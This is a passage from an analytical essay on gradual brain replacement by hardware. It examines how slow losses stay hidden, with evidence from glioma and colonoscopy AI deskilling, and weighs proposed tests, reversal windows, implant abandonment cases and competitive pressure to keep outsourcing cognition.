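### Slow tumours and sudden strokes

Slow damage can also stay hidden because the brain compensates for it. Gliomas are tumours that arise from the brain's supporting cells. According to *Motor Network Plasticity and Low-Frequency Oscillations Abnormalities in Patients with Brain Gliomas*, slow-growing gliomas often cause no detectable deficit, even in or near areas that control movement or language. The review *Neuroplasticity* reports that obvious deficits are more common in people with acute strokes or fast-growing gliomas.

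Surgeons have observed the reorganisation directly. During an operation, they can briefly disrupt a patch of brain by stimulating it and see whether the patient loses an ability. In some patients who had two operations, patches that were essential during the first were no longer essential by the second. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* describes a tumour in the motor cortex after which control of movement shifted backwards, across the groove that normally separates the brain's movement and touch areas. In *Plasticity of the Primary Motor Cortex in Patients with Primary Brain Tumors*, 12 of 13 patients showed some reorganisation. Ten had recruited tissue near the injury, and eight had recruited the motor cortex on the other side of the brain.

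Gliomas are hard to compare with strokes because a stroke kills the tissue it affects, while a glioma can spread among neurons that continue to work. Damage of the same size on a scan may therefore represent very different losses. *Reducing the Cognitive Footprint of Brain Tumor Surgery* also points out that most knowledge of how brains reorganise comes from stroke patients. Some recovery is also fast. *Resection of Low-Grade Gliomas in the Face Area* reports that more than half of the patients who had facial weakness after surgery recovered within a week, which seems too quick for new long connections to grow, so existing pathways may have taken over. A finding of "no detectable deficit" also depends on the examination, since a test of strength and speech could miss slower thinking.

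Many of these patients noticed nothing before a seizure led doctors to scan them. They could still do what they had always done, but they had used up some of their spare capacity and couldn't feel how much was left.

In a gradual transition, this kind of compensation could hide faults in the hardware. Suppose that surgeons replace small areas a few months apart with parts that barely work, and that the remaining tissue takes over each time. The patient and the doctors would conclude that the parts were working. Deficits would appear only late in the process, when too little tissue remained to compensate. A slower schedule would give the brain more time to compensate, so it could delay this warning further.

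### Handing work to machines

People can also lose an ability because they stop using it. The most discussed recent case is in colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 highly experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. A trial switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in roughly the three months after.

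The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, on days without it. The fall of 6 percentage points could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that busier doctors hurried. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which would happen if those starting rates had partly been luck. The number of advanced adenomas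 found per examination barely changed.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the title *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may simply move their attention to parts of the job that the software doesn't do. They recommend regular practice with it switched off. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own study hypothesis-generating, and mention similar losses of manual skill among airline pilots who rely on automation.

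A more recent Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

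| Study and doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. But the software hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' detection, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and their general skill may have grown during the trial.

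Other evidence is mostly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software held steady, although three years of extra experience could have masked a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better, but they studied only six. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a wider review, found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI only in the Polish study. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that doctors lose skill, but a good trial is still needed to test this.

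The Polish and Norwegian researchers used examination records, which can't show whether the doctors noticed anything. If the Polish decline was real, it was probably too small for them to notice. Each doctor averaged 34 examinations without the software in the later period. About 10 of those would have found an adenoma at the old rate and about 8 at the new rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By this report's own calculation, a single doctor would need about 420 examinations before the change and another 420 after it for a drop of this size to be twice its statistical uncertainty. At 34 every three months, the second 420 alone would take about three years. A doctor who misses an adenoma also gets no sign of it at the time.

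Evidence on everyday navigation and memory is weaker. People who rely heavily on satellite navigation tend to be worse at finding their way without it, but this may be partly because people with a poor sense of direction rely on it more. People often remember less of what they expect to be able to look up, though the size of this effect is disputed. They usually notice these losses when the help disappears, such as when a driver's phone runs out of battery. Some don't mind the loss. Many adults, for example, know they can no longer recite their friends' phone numbers, but few have tried to relearn them.

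### Who does notice

Age-related hearing loss develops slowly, and the person affected may think everybody else has started to mumble. Relatives often notice it first because they have to repeat themselves and put up with a loud television. Relatives can also spot advanced glaucoma. *Detecting possible glaucoma with only limited equipment* advises health workers to ask relatives whether the patient has trouble getting around or takes a long time to find things in plain view, such as fruit on a table.

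According to *Impact of glaucoma on the spatial frequency processing of scenes*, some people with glaucoma report difficulties in daily life when the standard test shows only a slight loss. That test measures whether a person can see small dots of light, while everyday vision also involves recognising objects and scenes. Most of the patients Crabb and colleagues interviewed were aware of some loss, and often described it through activities such as driving, reading or finding the cursor on a computer screen.

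In these cases, the loss makes someone fail at a task that matters, and they or someone close to them sees the failure. This supports the argument from time to notice, as long as the failures still happen.

### When the hardware covers the loss

People with hybrid brains might not notice a slow loss of function. Hardware that filled in a forgotten name or corrected a clumsy movement would remove the kind of failures that alert people to glaucoma or hearing loss. Relatives would be no more likely to notice, because they would see only the combined behavior of brain and hardware. The Polish decline came to light because the software was repeatedly switched off during a trial. Detection was 25.3% on days with the software, which, taken at face value, means the software hid about half of the 6-point loss.

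A simple model, again original arithmetic, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the hardware makes up a share c of whatever ability the biological brain has lost, and that people notice once performance falls by a share t. The biological loss at which they notice is then

L = t / (1 − c)

Suppose also that people notice a 10% fall, and that the brain loses 5% of its original ability each year for 20 years. Without help from hardware, they would notice after two years. If the hardware covered half of the loss, as in the Polish clinics, they would notice after four years, and if it covered 80%, after ten. At 90% coverage, they would notice only after 20 years, when no biological ability remained. At 95%, overall performance would never fall by more than 5%, so nobody would notice while the hardware worked.

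In practice, hardware might compensate well for lost memory and badly for lost judgment, so a relative could notice the change in judgment years before anyone suspected memory loss. The hardware could also record how the person performed in earlier years, which a glaucoma patient's eye can't do. But the supplier and most of its customers would want the hardware to compensate for as many failures as possible.

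## Which tests could reveal a loss while the brain is still there?

If hardware masks failures in everyday life, finding them requires deliberate testing. Most proposed tests either compare a new part with the living tissue it replaces or use living tissue to evaluate it, so they only work while that tissue is alive. Calculations without a named source are original.

### Moravec's button

Moravec's button lets a patient switch between a clump of about 100 neurons and the program that simulates it before the surgeon removes the clump. The link needs little bandwidth, about 4.3 million bits/s in and 850 bits/s out by the earlier estimate, but its signals must arrive within about a millisecond.

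A single clump is too small to test this way. It contains about a billionth of the brain's neurons, so the patient would probably feel no difference even if the program did nothing. The button can only be useful for much larger pieces of tissue, such as a whole area of cortex.

The patient also knows whether the button is down. Someone who expects no difference may overlook a slight one, and a nervous patient may imagine one. A blind version would avoid this. The patient first tries both settings, knowing which is which. Then, on each of 20 trials, a computer picks the tissue or the program at random, and the patient says which one is running. Neither the patient nor the staff see the computer's picks until the end.

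A patient who only guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right out of 20, so a score of 15 is fairly good evidence of a real difference. A lower score is much weaker evidence that there is none. Suppose the patient truly senses the program on one trial in five and guesses on the rest. They will be right 60% of the time, but will still score below 15, and so the test will miss the difference, about 87% of the time.

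More trials would help. With 200 trials and a pass mark of 115, the chance of passing by luck is still about 2%, but the patient who is right 60% of the time now passes about 79% of the time. False alarms add up when doctors test many parts. Testing each of 360 areas of cortex with 20 trials would produce about seven false alarms, which doctors could check by repeating the test. Testing 860 million clumps the same way would produce about 18 million.

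Each trial must also be long enough to reveal poor learning. A program that copies the tissue's immediate responses but learns badly could feel normal for an hour and cause problems over a week. If each trial had to last about a week to catch this, 20 trials would take 20 weeks and 200 would take nearly four years. The tissue would also need to keep receiving its usual signals while the program was running in its place. Otherwise the tissue would be out of date when it was switched back in, and the patient might notice that sudden change rather than any difference between the tissue and the program.

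A good score shows that the two parts affect the rest of the brain differently, but not that one of them supports less experience. If one part exactly duplicated the other, the patient would be right half the time, whether or not their experience had changed.

### Why many small steps can hide a large change

Because Moravec's patient never compares the new brain with the original, small differences could build up unnoticed. A standard model of perception shows how large the total could become. It assumes that the patient judges each trial from an internal impression that varies randomly. If the average impression differs between the two settings by d standard deviations, the share of correct answers is

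Φ(d / 2)

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. (It has nothing to do with the Φ of integrated information theory.)

Suppose each step shifts the patient's average impression by d = 0.05. The patient would correctly tell whether a step had been made 51% of the time, and would need about 21,000 trials to have a good chance of proving a difference. If 100 steps all shift the impression in the same direction, the total shift is d = 5. A patient who could switch between the first state and the last would tell them apart correctly more than 99% of the time.

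Errors in random directions would partly cancel out, so a hundred of them would typically add up to about ten steps' worth, or d = 0.5, which gives about 60% correct. The dangerous errors are therefore the ones that every part shares, such as those from a chip design that always responds slightly late or omits the same chemical signal.

Keeping the old tissue alive would allow the larger comparison, because one switch could then bring back everything replaced so far. Wiley and Koene's master switch would make this possible even though it skips the hybrid stage. But switching the whole brain at once would leave no part of it constant, so the patient would have to compare the two versions using memories copied from one to the other. It would be better to switch a large region while the rest of the brain stays the same.

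### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2016) proposes a test of experience itself. While the patient is awake, surgeons use a chip to replace a part of the brain that underlies some aspect of consciousness. The patient then checks whether anything has disappeared, such as part of the visual field. Schneider says the patient will probably notice any such loss, which would be a sign that the chip is made of the wrong material. If years of better engineering never fixed the problem, people should perhaps conclude that the material can't support consciousness.

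Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe a gentler version in which the living region is only suppressed temporarily while the chip does its work. For an average area of cortex, the chip would need a link of about 115 million bits/s. The pieces should also be smaller than the minimum basis of consciousness in any serious theory, so that a loss would appear gradually.

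Udell and Schwitzgebel object to the test much as Schwitzgebel objects to Chalmers's argument. They say that anyone who distrusts a fully artificial brain has no clear reason to trust the same person halfway through the replacement. A doubter who thinks genuine introspection is never wrong can question whether the half-replaced person is introspecting at all, and one who thinks introspection can be wrong can suspect that the person's report is mistaken.

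Going slowly doesn't solve this. Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that people sometimes fall into an error more easily when it happens gradually. They accept that the worry would shrink if any loss were sure to come early, while nearly all of the brain was still biological, but they see no good reason to assume that.

Schneider's closest reply to Udell and Schwitzgebel predates their paper. Schwitzgebel had raised the possibility of a chip that falsely tells its owner that experience is still there. Schneider answered that building such a "sham qualia chip" would take a deliberate and expensive effort, so the researchers would know what they had done. Schwitzgebel doubted that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. Udell and Schwitzgebel later argued that a chip designed to copy a region's signals would produce the same reports as a side effect, even if nobody intended to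 deceive.

This seems right for very good copies. Schneider, however, doesn't expect brain chips to be exact duplicates, and her test is more useful for crude chips. A chip that failed to pass on part of the visual field would leave the patient with less to report. Even then, "you will probably notice" is optimistic, because many glaucoma patients miss the gaps in their sight. Doctors would do better to test each part of the visual field while switching between chip and tissue than to wait for a complaint.

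Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because the surgeons may have wired a good chip badly. A commenter on Schneider's post adds that a piece of a friend's brain, installed in your head, might have experiences that you couldn't detect. A chip could likewise have experiences that the patient couldn't detect.

Udell and Schwitzgebel see a more modest use for the test, which is to check how an emulation is organised. An emulation made all at once might behave normally but be organised very differently inside, for example by passing signals in only one direction where the brain uses loops. Replacing the brain piece by piece could expose the difference, because each piece would have to work with the living tissue around it. The result would interest supporters of integrated information theory, who care about such loops, but it would be only indirect evidence about experience.

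### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, proposes joining a living hemisphere to an artificial one and asking the person, whose own tissue is intact, what they see. OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020) summarises the question as whether the left and right halves of the visual field appear as a unified whole. If they do, Watanabe would conclude that the artificial hemisphere is conscious and that its consciousness has joined that of the living one.

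In Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, surgeons would cut the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles that join the hemispheres, the anterior and posterior commissures, and insert the interface, a flat chip with electrodes on both faces. A coating of biological tissue would encourage the cut axons to grow onto the chip and attach. Each electrode could then read from or write to a particular axon, which would avoid the scattered activation that Histed and colleagues found with electrodes inside the cortex.

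The artificial hemisphere would be a simulated network of spiking neurons. Engineers would take its wiring from scans of dead brains and train the network on a lifetime's worth of video. Watanabe thought building the hardware might take about a decade if all went well. He expects it to be harder to tune the network until it behaves like a mammal's brain.

That is ambitious, because reaching all 260 million callosal fibres would take about 4,000 times as many electrodes as BISC has. Getting there in ten years from the N1's 1,024 channels would mean doubling the channel count about every seven months. If the callosum's cross-section is about 6.5 square centimetres, the electrodes would sit less than two thousandths of a millimetre apart. Camera sensors have pixels that small, but they don't have to pass current into living fibres. Cut axons in the adult brain also barely regrow by themselves,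 so the coating would have to make them regrow, which medicine can't yet do. The patient would have a split brain until it worked.

Watanabe claims two advantages for his test. The first is that a living person reports what they see, whereas a machine questioned on its own might talk about experience only because of how engineers built or trained it. The second is that the set-up differs from an ordinary visual implant, which stimulates living visual cortex and may produce experience there even if the camera has none. Watanabe assumes that the hemispheres form a "master-master" system, in which each produces the experience of its own half of the scene rather than just displaying a picture sent by the other. *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (Watanabe, 2014) argues that, if the interface copies the natural connections, the person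 will experience the machine's half in detail only if the machine generates that experience.

But the living hemisphere may only be receiving information. By the middle estimate, the callosum carries about 1.1 billion bits/s in each direction, roughly a hundred times what one optic nerve carries in ordinary use. Even a small part of that could carry a good description of half a scene. The living side could also learn to build its own picture from the signals, as people learn to see in a limited way with a display on the tongue. If a much simpler device sent the same signals, the living hemisphere would give the same report.

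Watanabe might answer that the natural connections between visual areas are too sparse to carry a full picture. He predicts that if the machine is conscious, there should be two objects that the person can tell apart by experience even though nothing crossing the interface distinguishes them. He admits that this would violate physics as we know it, but thinks something similar probably happens in healthy brains.

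This prediction shows why the objection is hard to avoid. To report reliably which of two equally likely objects is present, the living hemisphere needs one bit of information. If that bit crosses the interface, ordinary communication can explain the report, and if it doesn't cross and there is no other route, the report can't be reliable.

Watanabe proposes that rapid, chaotic fluctuations in neural activity are consciousness itself, and that they link the hemispheres without carrying information in the usual sense. But if the fluctuations reliably change which object the person names, they carry information about the object, however hard it is to decode.

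He also suggests an easier experiment in animals. Researchers would cut the connections between two living hemispheres and replace them with an artificial link that can filter out the fluctuations. If the animal could match objects across the two halves of its vision with the full link but not with the filtered one, he would count this as strong support for his hypothesis. A simpler explanation would be that the animal had too little information, since removing rapid changes from a fibre's activity also removes information. The experiment would still help measure how good an artificial link has to be.

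The Qualia Computing blog post *A workable solution to the problem of other minds* (2015) proposes a test in which the tester connects their brain to the other system and gives it a puzzle that supposedly can be solved only by comparing experiences, such as how different various sensations feel from one another. Such a puzzle is hard to find. A computer with data on which colours people find similar could arrange them correctly without seeing any, and an exact duplicate of a human hemisphere would solve whatever the original could.

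Watanabe's test improves on Schneider's in one way, because the person reporting can keep a whole biological hemisphere, including the one that speaks. It would also be good at revealing functional faults. If the person couldn't name objects in the machine's half of the visual field, or couldn't match them with objects in the other half, that would show that the link or the artificial hemisphere was failing. As with the chip test, however, a blank half wouldn't prove that the machine had no experience, because the two sides might each be conscious but separate, as the hemispheres of a split-brain patient may be.

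### Switching one part off

Doctors already use the Wada test to switch off one hemisphere of a patient's brain for a few minutes. They inject a short-acting anaesthetic into an artery that supplies that hemisphere. The arm on the opposite side goes limp, and the doctors ask the patient to name objects, follow instructions and remember what they have seen. If speech stops, the anaesthetised hemisphere probably handles language, so surgeons planning epilepsy surgery know to take care there. Many hospitals now use brain scans instead.

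The easiest hybrid version seems to be turning off the hardware and testing what the biological brain can do alone. This needs no working link, and it would expose losses that the hardware had been compensating for. In the earlier model, where the brain loses 5% of its original ability each year and hardware covers 90% of the loss, performance after ten years has fallen by only 5%. With the hardware off, it falls by 50%. A yearly test could therefore find a 10% loss after two years, while people who saw only the hybrid would not see a loss of that size until year twenty.

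A person might score poorly because of damage, but they might also be out of practice or need a few hours to adjust to working without help. Practicing regularly with the hardware off, as some doctors recommend doing with colonoscopy software, would make the results easier to interpret. Doing so would become riskier as the hardware took over more functions, since a person couldn't safely switch off hardware that controlled their breathing.

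Switching off the tissue while leaving the hardware running would show whether the hardware could do the work alone. Doctors might use drugs, cooling or magnetic pulses, but none of these turns tissue on and off as cleanly as a switch controls a chip. Qualia Computing's *Wada Test + Phenomenal Puzzles* suggests using the Wada test to look for separate minds in the two hemispheres. It lists confusion, neglect of one side and loss of verbal comprehension among the symptoms that a more precise version of the test might need to avoid.

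Asking the person afterwards wouldn't settle whether they had been conscious while running on hardware, because they would rely on memories the hardware had written. Even in the ordinary Wada test, some patients later deny that their arm was paralysed.

### Relatives and clinicians

Relatives and clinicians can look for losses without any link. A relative may notice a change in humour, patience or judgment that the person cannot see. Clinicians can measure memory, attention and reaction time and compare the results with those from before the transition.

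People often improve at a test by taking it repeatedly, which can hide a decline, so clinicians should vary the questions. Relatives who see someone every day may not notice slow changes, so an old friend who visits once a year could be a better judge. Comparing the person with recordings made before the first operation would be better still.

Relatives could also take part in the blind switching test. They might spend a day with the patient while a computer chose whether to run a region of tissue or its replacement, then guess which had been running. As with the patient's own guesses, 20 days of testing would miss most small differences. But a relative's brain doesn't change during the test, which is an advantage when the replaced region might affect the patient's judgment. Relatives and clinicians would still miss any loss of experience that left behaviour unchanged.

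### When each test has to happen

The tests depend on different amounts of living tissue:

| Test | What must still be alive | Latest time to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one region | the tissue in that region | before surgeons remove it |
| Comparing the hybrid with the original | all the tissue replaced so far | before surgeons remove any of it |
| Schneider's chip test | enough of the brain for others to trust the report | early, though nobody can say exactly when |
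| Watanabe's test | one working hemisphere and the deep structures that keep it awake | before that hemisphere fails or is replaced |
| Turning off the hardware | enough tissue to work alone | while the person can safely do without the hardware |
| Relatives and clinicians | none, if good records exist | any time, but the records must come from before the start |

The most informative comparison is also the first to become impossible, because it requires switching back to the whole original brain, which nobody can do once surgeons remove any region. A plan that removed each region as soon as it passed its own test would rule out this comparison at the first removal.

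The hybrid stage also has to last long enough for the tests. Testing one region with 200 week-long trials takes almost four years, and its tissue has to stay alive and up to date throughout. If implant capacity doubled every year, the stage between BT's strip and a link as wide as the callosum would last just over three years, too short to finish one test. At the historical rate of growth, it would last about 23 years, enough for five or six such tests in a row. Surgeons could test more regions by switching several at once in independent random patterns, or by slowing down the transition, but they would have to plan for either before removing any tissue.

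## Could a noticed loss still be reversed?

Suppose that a test finds a real loss several years into a transition, and that everyone concerned believes the result. Going back would then require four things:

- living tissue that can still do its old job
- a way for the brain to regain memories formed during the hybrid stage
- a safe way to switch off or remove the device
- someone willing to act, with a clinic or company able to help

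All four become harder to secure as time passes. Calculations without a named source are again original.

### Keeping the tissue ready

Leaving a replaced brain area in the skull helps only if its neurons survive and still function as they did before. Cutting a neuron's axon can kill the whole cell. When researchers cut a rat's optic nerve close to the eye, most of the retinal cells that send axons through it die within about two weeks.

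Neurons that survive without their usual input may start responding to something else. In monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm more than a decade earlier, touching the face activated cortex that had once served the hand. Adults who have been deaf for decades also tend to benefit less from a cochlear implant than those who lost their hearing recently.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Amputees can still activate the brain's former hand area by trying to move the missing hand, and some people who receive a transplanted hand years later regain feeling in it. Age also matters. A kitten with one eye covered in its first months may never see well through that eye, while covering an adult cat's eye for as long does little harm.

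Adult cortex therefore seems to keep much of its basic organisation when its input stops. But these examples involve touch, hearing and sight, which work in much the same way throughout adult life. An area that helps someone do their job or understand their friends has to keep learning, so after ten idle years it would be out of date. The rest of the brain would also have adapted to the hardware's signals and would have to readjust to the tissue's. A person could slow the decline by using the tissue regularly, perhaps one day a week with the hardware off, but nobody knows how much practice would be enough.

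### Getting the memories back

A person's brain might be unable to take back memories even if hardware had stored them perfectly. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits/s, a year of 16-hour waking days comes to 210 million bits. The 115 million bits/s link estimated for a replacement hippocampus could send that in about two seconds, but nobody knows how to write a year of memories into living cortex.

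If the person had to relearn the material by reading it at 40 bits/s, each hybrid year would take three months of waking time to recover, and ten hybrid years would take two and a half years. Most of the material wouldn't be worth keeping, so the real time could be much shorter. But the person would know their past only as something they had read, as if in a diary.

The problem would be smaller if the living hippocampus had kept working throughout, because the brain would have formed some memories of its own. Someone whose artificial hippocampus was faulty might have to choose between keeping it and forming few new memories.

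### Taking the device out

Doctors have removed many neural implants, though none did much of a patient's thinking. Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, reviewed 100 publications on removal. Two-thirds were about deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses into the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and other conditions. Medical complications appeared as a reason for removal in 83 publications, and infection in 67. Reported infection rates ranged from 1.6% to 46.7%.

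Removing the hardware can itself be dangerous. A few people with Parkinson's disease became severely ill after losing their brain stimulators, with unstable heart rate and blood pressure, and some nearly died. Two others had a similar crisis because they couldn't afford an emergency replacement. One likely reason is that the disease keeps advancing while the stimulator controls its symptoms, so years of hidden decline appear at once when stimulation stops. Hardware that made up for a failing memory could hide decline in the same way until it was removed.

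Switching a device off and leaving it in place avoids surgery, and doctors can turn it on again if the patient gets worse. But the old hardware can still cause medical problems, and it may occupy the space a better device would need. The psychological risks of removal are largely unknown, because none of the publications Vooijs and colleagues reviewed systematically assessed patients' mental health before and after removal.

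### A patient who wanted to keep her implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant from NeuroVista in 2010, when she was 49. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a profile of her in The New Yorker, describes a strip of 16 electrodes on the surface of her brain, wired to a transmitter in her chest. Computers learned the patterns that came before her seizures, and a handheld unit showed a red light about 15 minutes before one was due, which gave her time to take medication. She had about three seizures a month before the trial and none during it, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*.

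NeuroVista spent $70 million and then ran out of investors. The implant's battery lasted only about three years, and nobody would be left to replace it or deal with a broken wire or an infection. Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. She agreed to the removal in 2013 and was the last participant to have it done. She mourned the device and described it as a lost part of herself.

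The Star-Telegram reports that her seizures returned at first. But she was free of them again when The New Yorker's reporter met her in 2020. The implant had helped her recognise a fluttery feeling that came before a seizure, and she now took medication when she felt it. She still missed the device and said she would love to have another.

By contrast, Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22, hated her implant almost immediately. Its warning light flashed constantly because the device was detecting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed and was very relieved when surgeons removed the implant.

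Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the trial's 15 patients. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control, one ignored its warnings, and one felt that it left her with no control. The same device can therefore feel like part of one person and like an intruder to another, though six interviews are too few to show how common each reaction is.

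### Implants without a company

The Argus II is an implant that gives blind people a crude form of vision. More than 350 people had one when its manufacturer, Second Sight, began phasing it out in 2019, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. Severe financial trouble soon followed, and users could no longer count on repairs or upgrades.

Barbara Campbell had used her implant for four years when it shut down as she was changing trains in a New York subway station. She heard three beeps, and then the patches of light and dark she saw through it disappeared, according to an extract from IEEE Spectrum's investigation published by Science Friday. Terry Byland, who has an implant in each eye, told IEEE Spectrum that he was fine as long as nothing broke, but that nobody could fix it if something did. BioEdge quotes the investigation's warning that a dead implant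 can interfere with MRI scans and may be painful or expensive to remove.

The University of Basel reports that more than 700 people with implants for cluster headaches lost the use of the software that controlled the implants after Autonomic Technologies ran out of money in late 2019. Researchers there call such cases "neuroabandonment".

These failures are forced reversals, in which the user loses the hardware whether or not the brain is ready to manage alone. Campbell had no natural sight to fall back on. A hybrid whose supplier collapsed could likewise be left with only what their brain could still do. If a supplier had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would have a 40% chance of failing within ten years and a 69% chance within the 23-year hybrid stage that historical growth would allow.

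### Was the removal itself a loss?

Losing the device was clearly a loss for Leggett, even though its removal went about as well as anyone could hope. Her brain was intact, the operation was safe, and she eventually managed without seizures. The link was also very weak. It wrote nothing into her brain and communicated with her through a few lights and sounds. Her attachment seems to have come from how much she relied on the device, so people may become unwilling to give one up long before it has enough bandwidth to share their thinking.

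In *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again*, Tubig and Gilbert (2023) distinguish two harms that removing an implant can cause: losing an ability that a person's way of life depends on, and losing something that has come to feel like part of them. They interviewed a paralysed man whose implant let him move his arm again. He said that losing such a device, if he had expected to keep it forever, would be almost as traumatic as a second spinal injury. He was imagining this, since he had known from the start that his own device was temporary. His account suggests that telling people early that they may have to go back might reduce the harm.

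Telling them early would help less with a true hybrid. Leggett felt that the device was part of her, but her own brain still did all her thinking. A hybrid's hardware would do some of the thinking, so reversal would cause a loss of its own, which the person would have to weigh against the one they had noticed.

### How long the window lasts

The reversal window depends on how fast the hardware takes over. Suppose the outside share, the part of a person's mental work done by external computing, doubles every T years. If harm becomes detectable when the share reaches a, and reversal becomes impossible when it reaches b, the window W is

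W = T × log₂(b / a)

If a loss is noticed when the share is 10% and can't be reversed after the share passes 60%, there are log₂ 6, or about 2.6, doublings in which to reverse it. That is about five years if the share doubles every two years, and under eight months if it doubles every three months.

Any delay shortens this time. The table shows how much would remain after one of the blind switching tests described earlier, if each trial lasted a week.

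| Doubling time | Whole window | Left after 20 trials | Left after 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 18.1 years | 17.7 years | 14.3 years |
| 2 years | 5.2 years | 4.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | none |
| 3 months | 7.8 months | 3.1 months | none |

People would also need time to arrange the test, argue about the result and prepare the brain to resume its old work. With a three-month doubling time, a routine yearly check-up has about a one in three chance of missing the window altogether.

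Finding harm earlier gains more time than keeping reversal possible for longer. Detecting it at 5% instead of 10% adds one doubling, while moving the point of no return from 60% to 100% adds only 0.7 of a doubling.

The thresholds are invented, and there is no agreed way to measure someone's "share of cognition". The formula also assumes the share doubles steadily, which can't continue as it approaches 100%. If the ratio of outside work to biological work doubled instead, it would grow from 1/9 to 3/2, which takes about 3.8 doublings. The window would then be seven and a half years at a two-year doubling time and 11 months at a three-month one. But the loss could become irreversible much sooner if surgeons removed an essential area or idle tissue deteriorated quickly.

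Pausing the takeover at the first warning would preserve most of the window for reversal, because the outside share would not grow during testing. The tissue would still age and the hardware would still collect new memories, but this would usually shorten the window far less than letting the share keep doubling. A pause also avoids the harm of removing a device because of a false alarm.

### Pressure to keep going

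A person with enough time to go back might still be unable to afford it. If colleagues who keep more hardware work faster, anyone who switches off their own hardware may lose their job or income.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, takes this pressure to an extreme in a scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers. People upload their minds, make many copies, and eventually learn to separate mental abilities into modules that can work with modules from other minds. An upload might rent arithmetic when it does its accounts, then rent language, and finally let a hired module run its personal life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient, so competitors gradually displace them. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious.

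Bostrom doesn't predict that this will happen. He allows that the most efficient bundle of modules might resemble a human mind, because each module may have to fit the others closely. He thinks it would be a disaster if minds with experiences worth having died out or became an ever smaller part of the population, because either way most resources would go to minds without such experiences.

His scenario begins after uploading, so it is a poor guide to how quickly competition would affect hybrids. It relies on minds copying themselves, perhaps doubling their numbers within days, which a person with a living brain can't do. Hybrids would compete mainly through wages, careers and military or political rivalry, which can push people hard but rarely eliminates everyone who is slower. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* nevertheless applies the scenario to living people, who replace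 more and more of their brains with programs until no experience remains. That outcome requires the programs to be unconscious, and people would be unsure whether they were.

A further objection is that people will pay for what they value. Someone who cares about doing their own thinking could accept a lower income, just as people now pay more for handmade goods or work fewer hours to see their children. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough:

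- The more efficient minds might take the others' property, by force or by influencing the law.
- People's values might change, so that they or their descendants stopped caring about what they were giving up.
- The survival of conscious minds is a public good. Many people might want it, but each could leave others to pay for it.

The point about public goods is weaker for hybrids. A person who keeps their own experience gets most of the benefit, so they have a strong reason to pay for it themselves. Changing values are a more serious problem, because the hardware might alter the preferences that would make someone want to go back. People also pay only to prevent losses they believe are real. If experience faded without any sign in behaviour, they might see no reason to give up a better salary.

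Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the valuable abilities, which would cost less than a complete ban. A single country that did this would fall behind less scrupulous rivals, so he argues that the policy needs a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making body at the top. It could be a democratic world government or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. He admits that a singleton could increase other risks, such as permanent global oppression, and Sotala doubts that one would work.

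Hybrids may need something less drastic, since it wouldn't have to govern the whole future of evolution. Countries could agree to limit how fast outside shares grow, or employers could agree to hold jobs open for people who pause. Such agreements would still be hard to enforce if faster hybrids gave one side a large military or economic advantage.

### Whose judgement counts?

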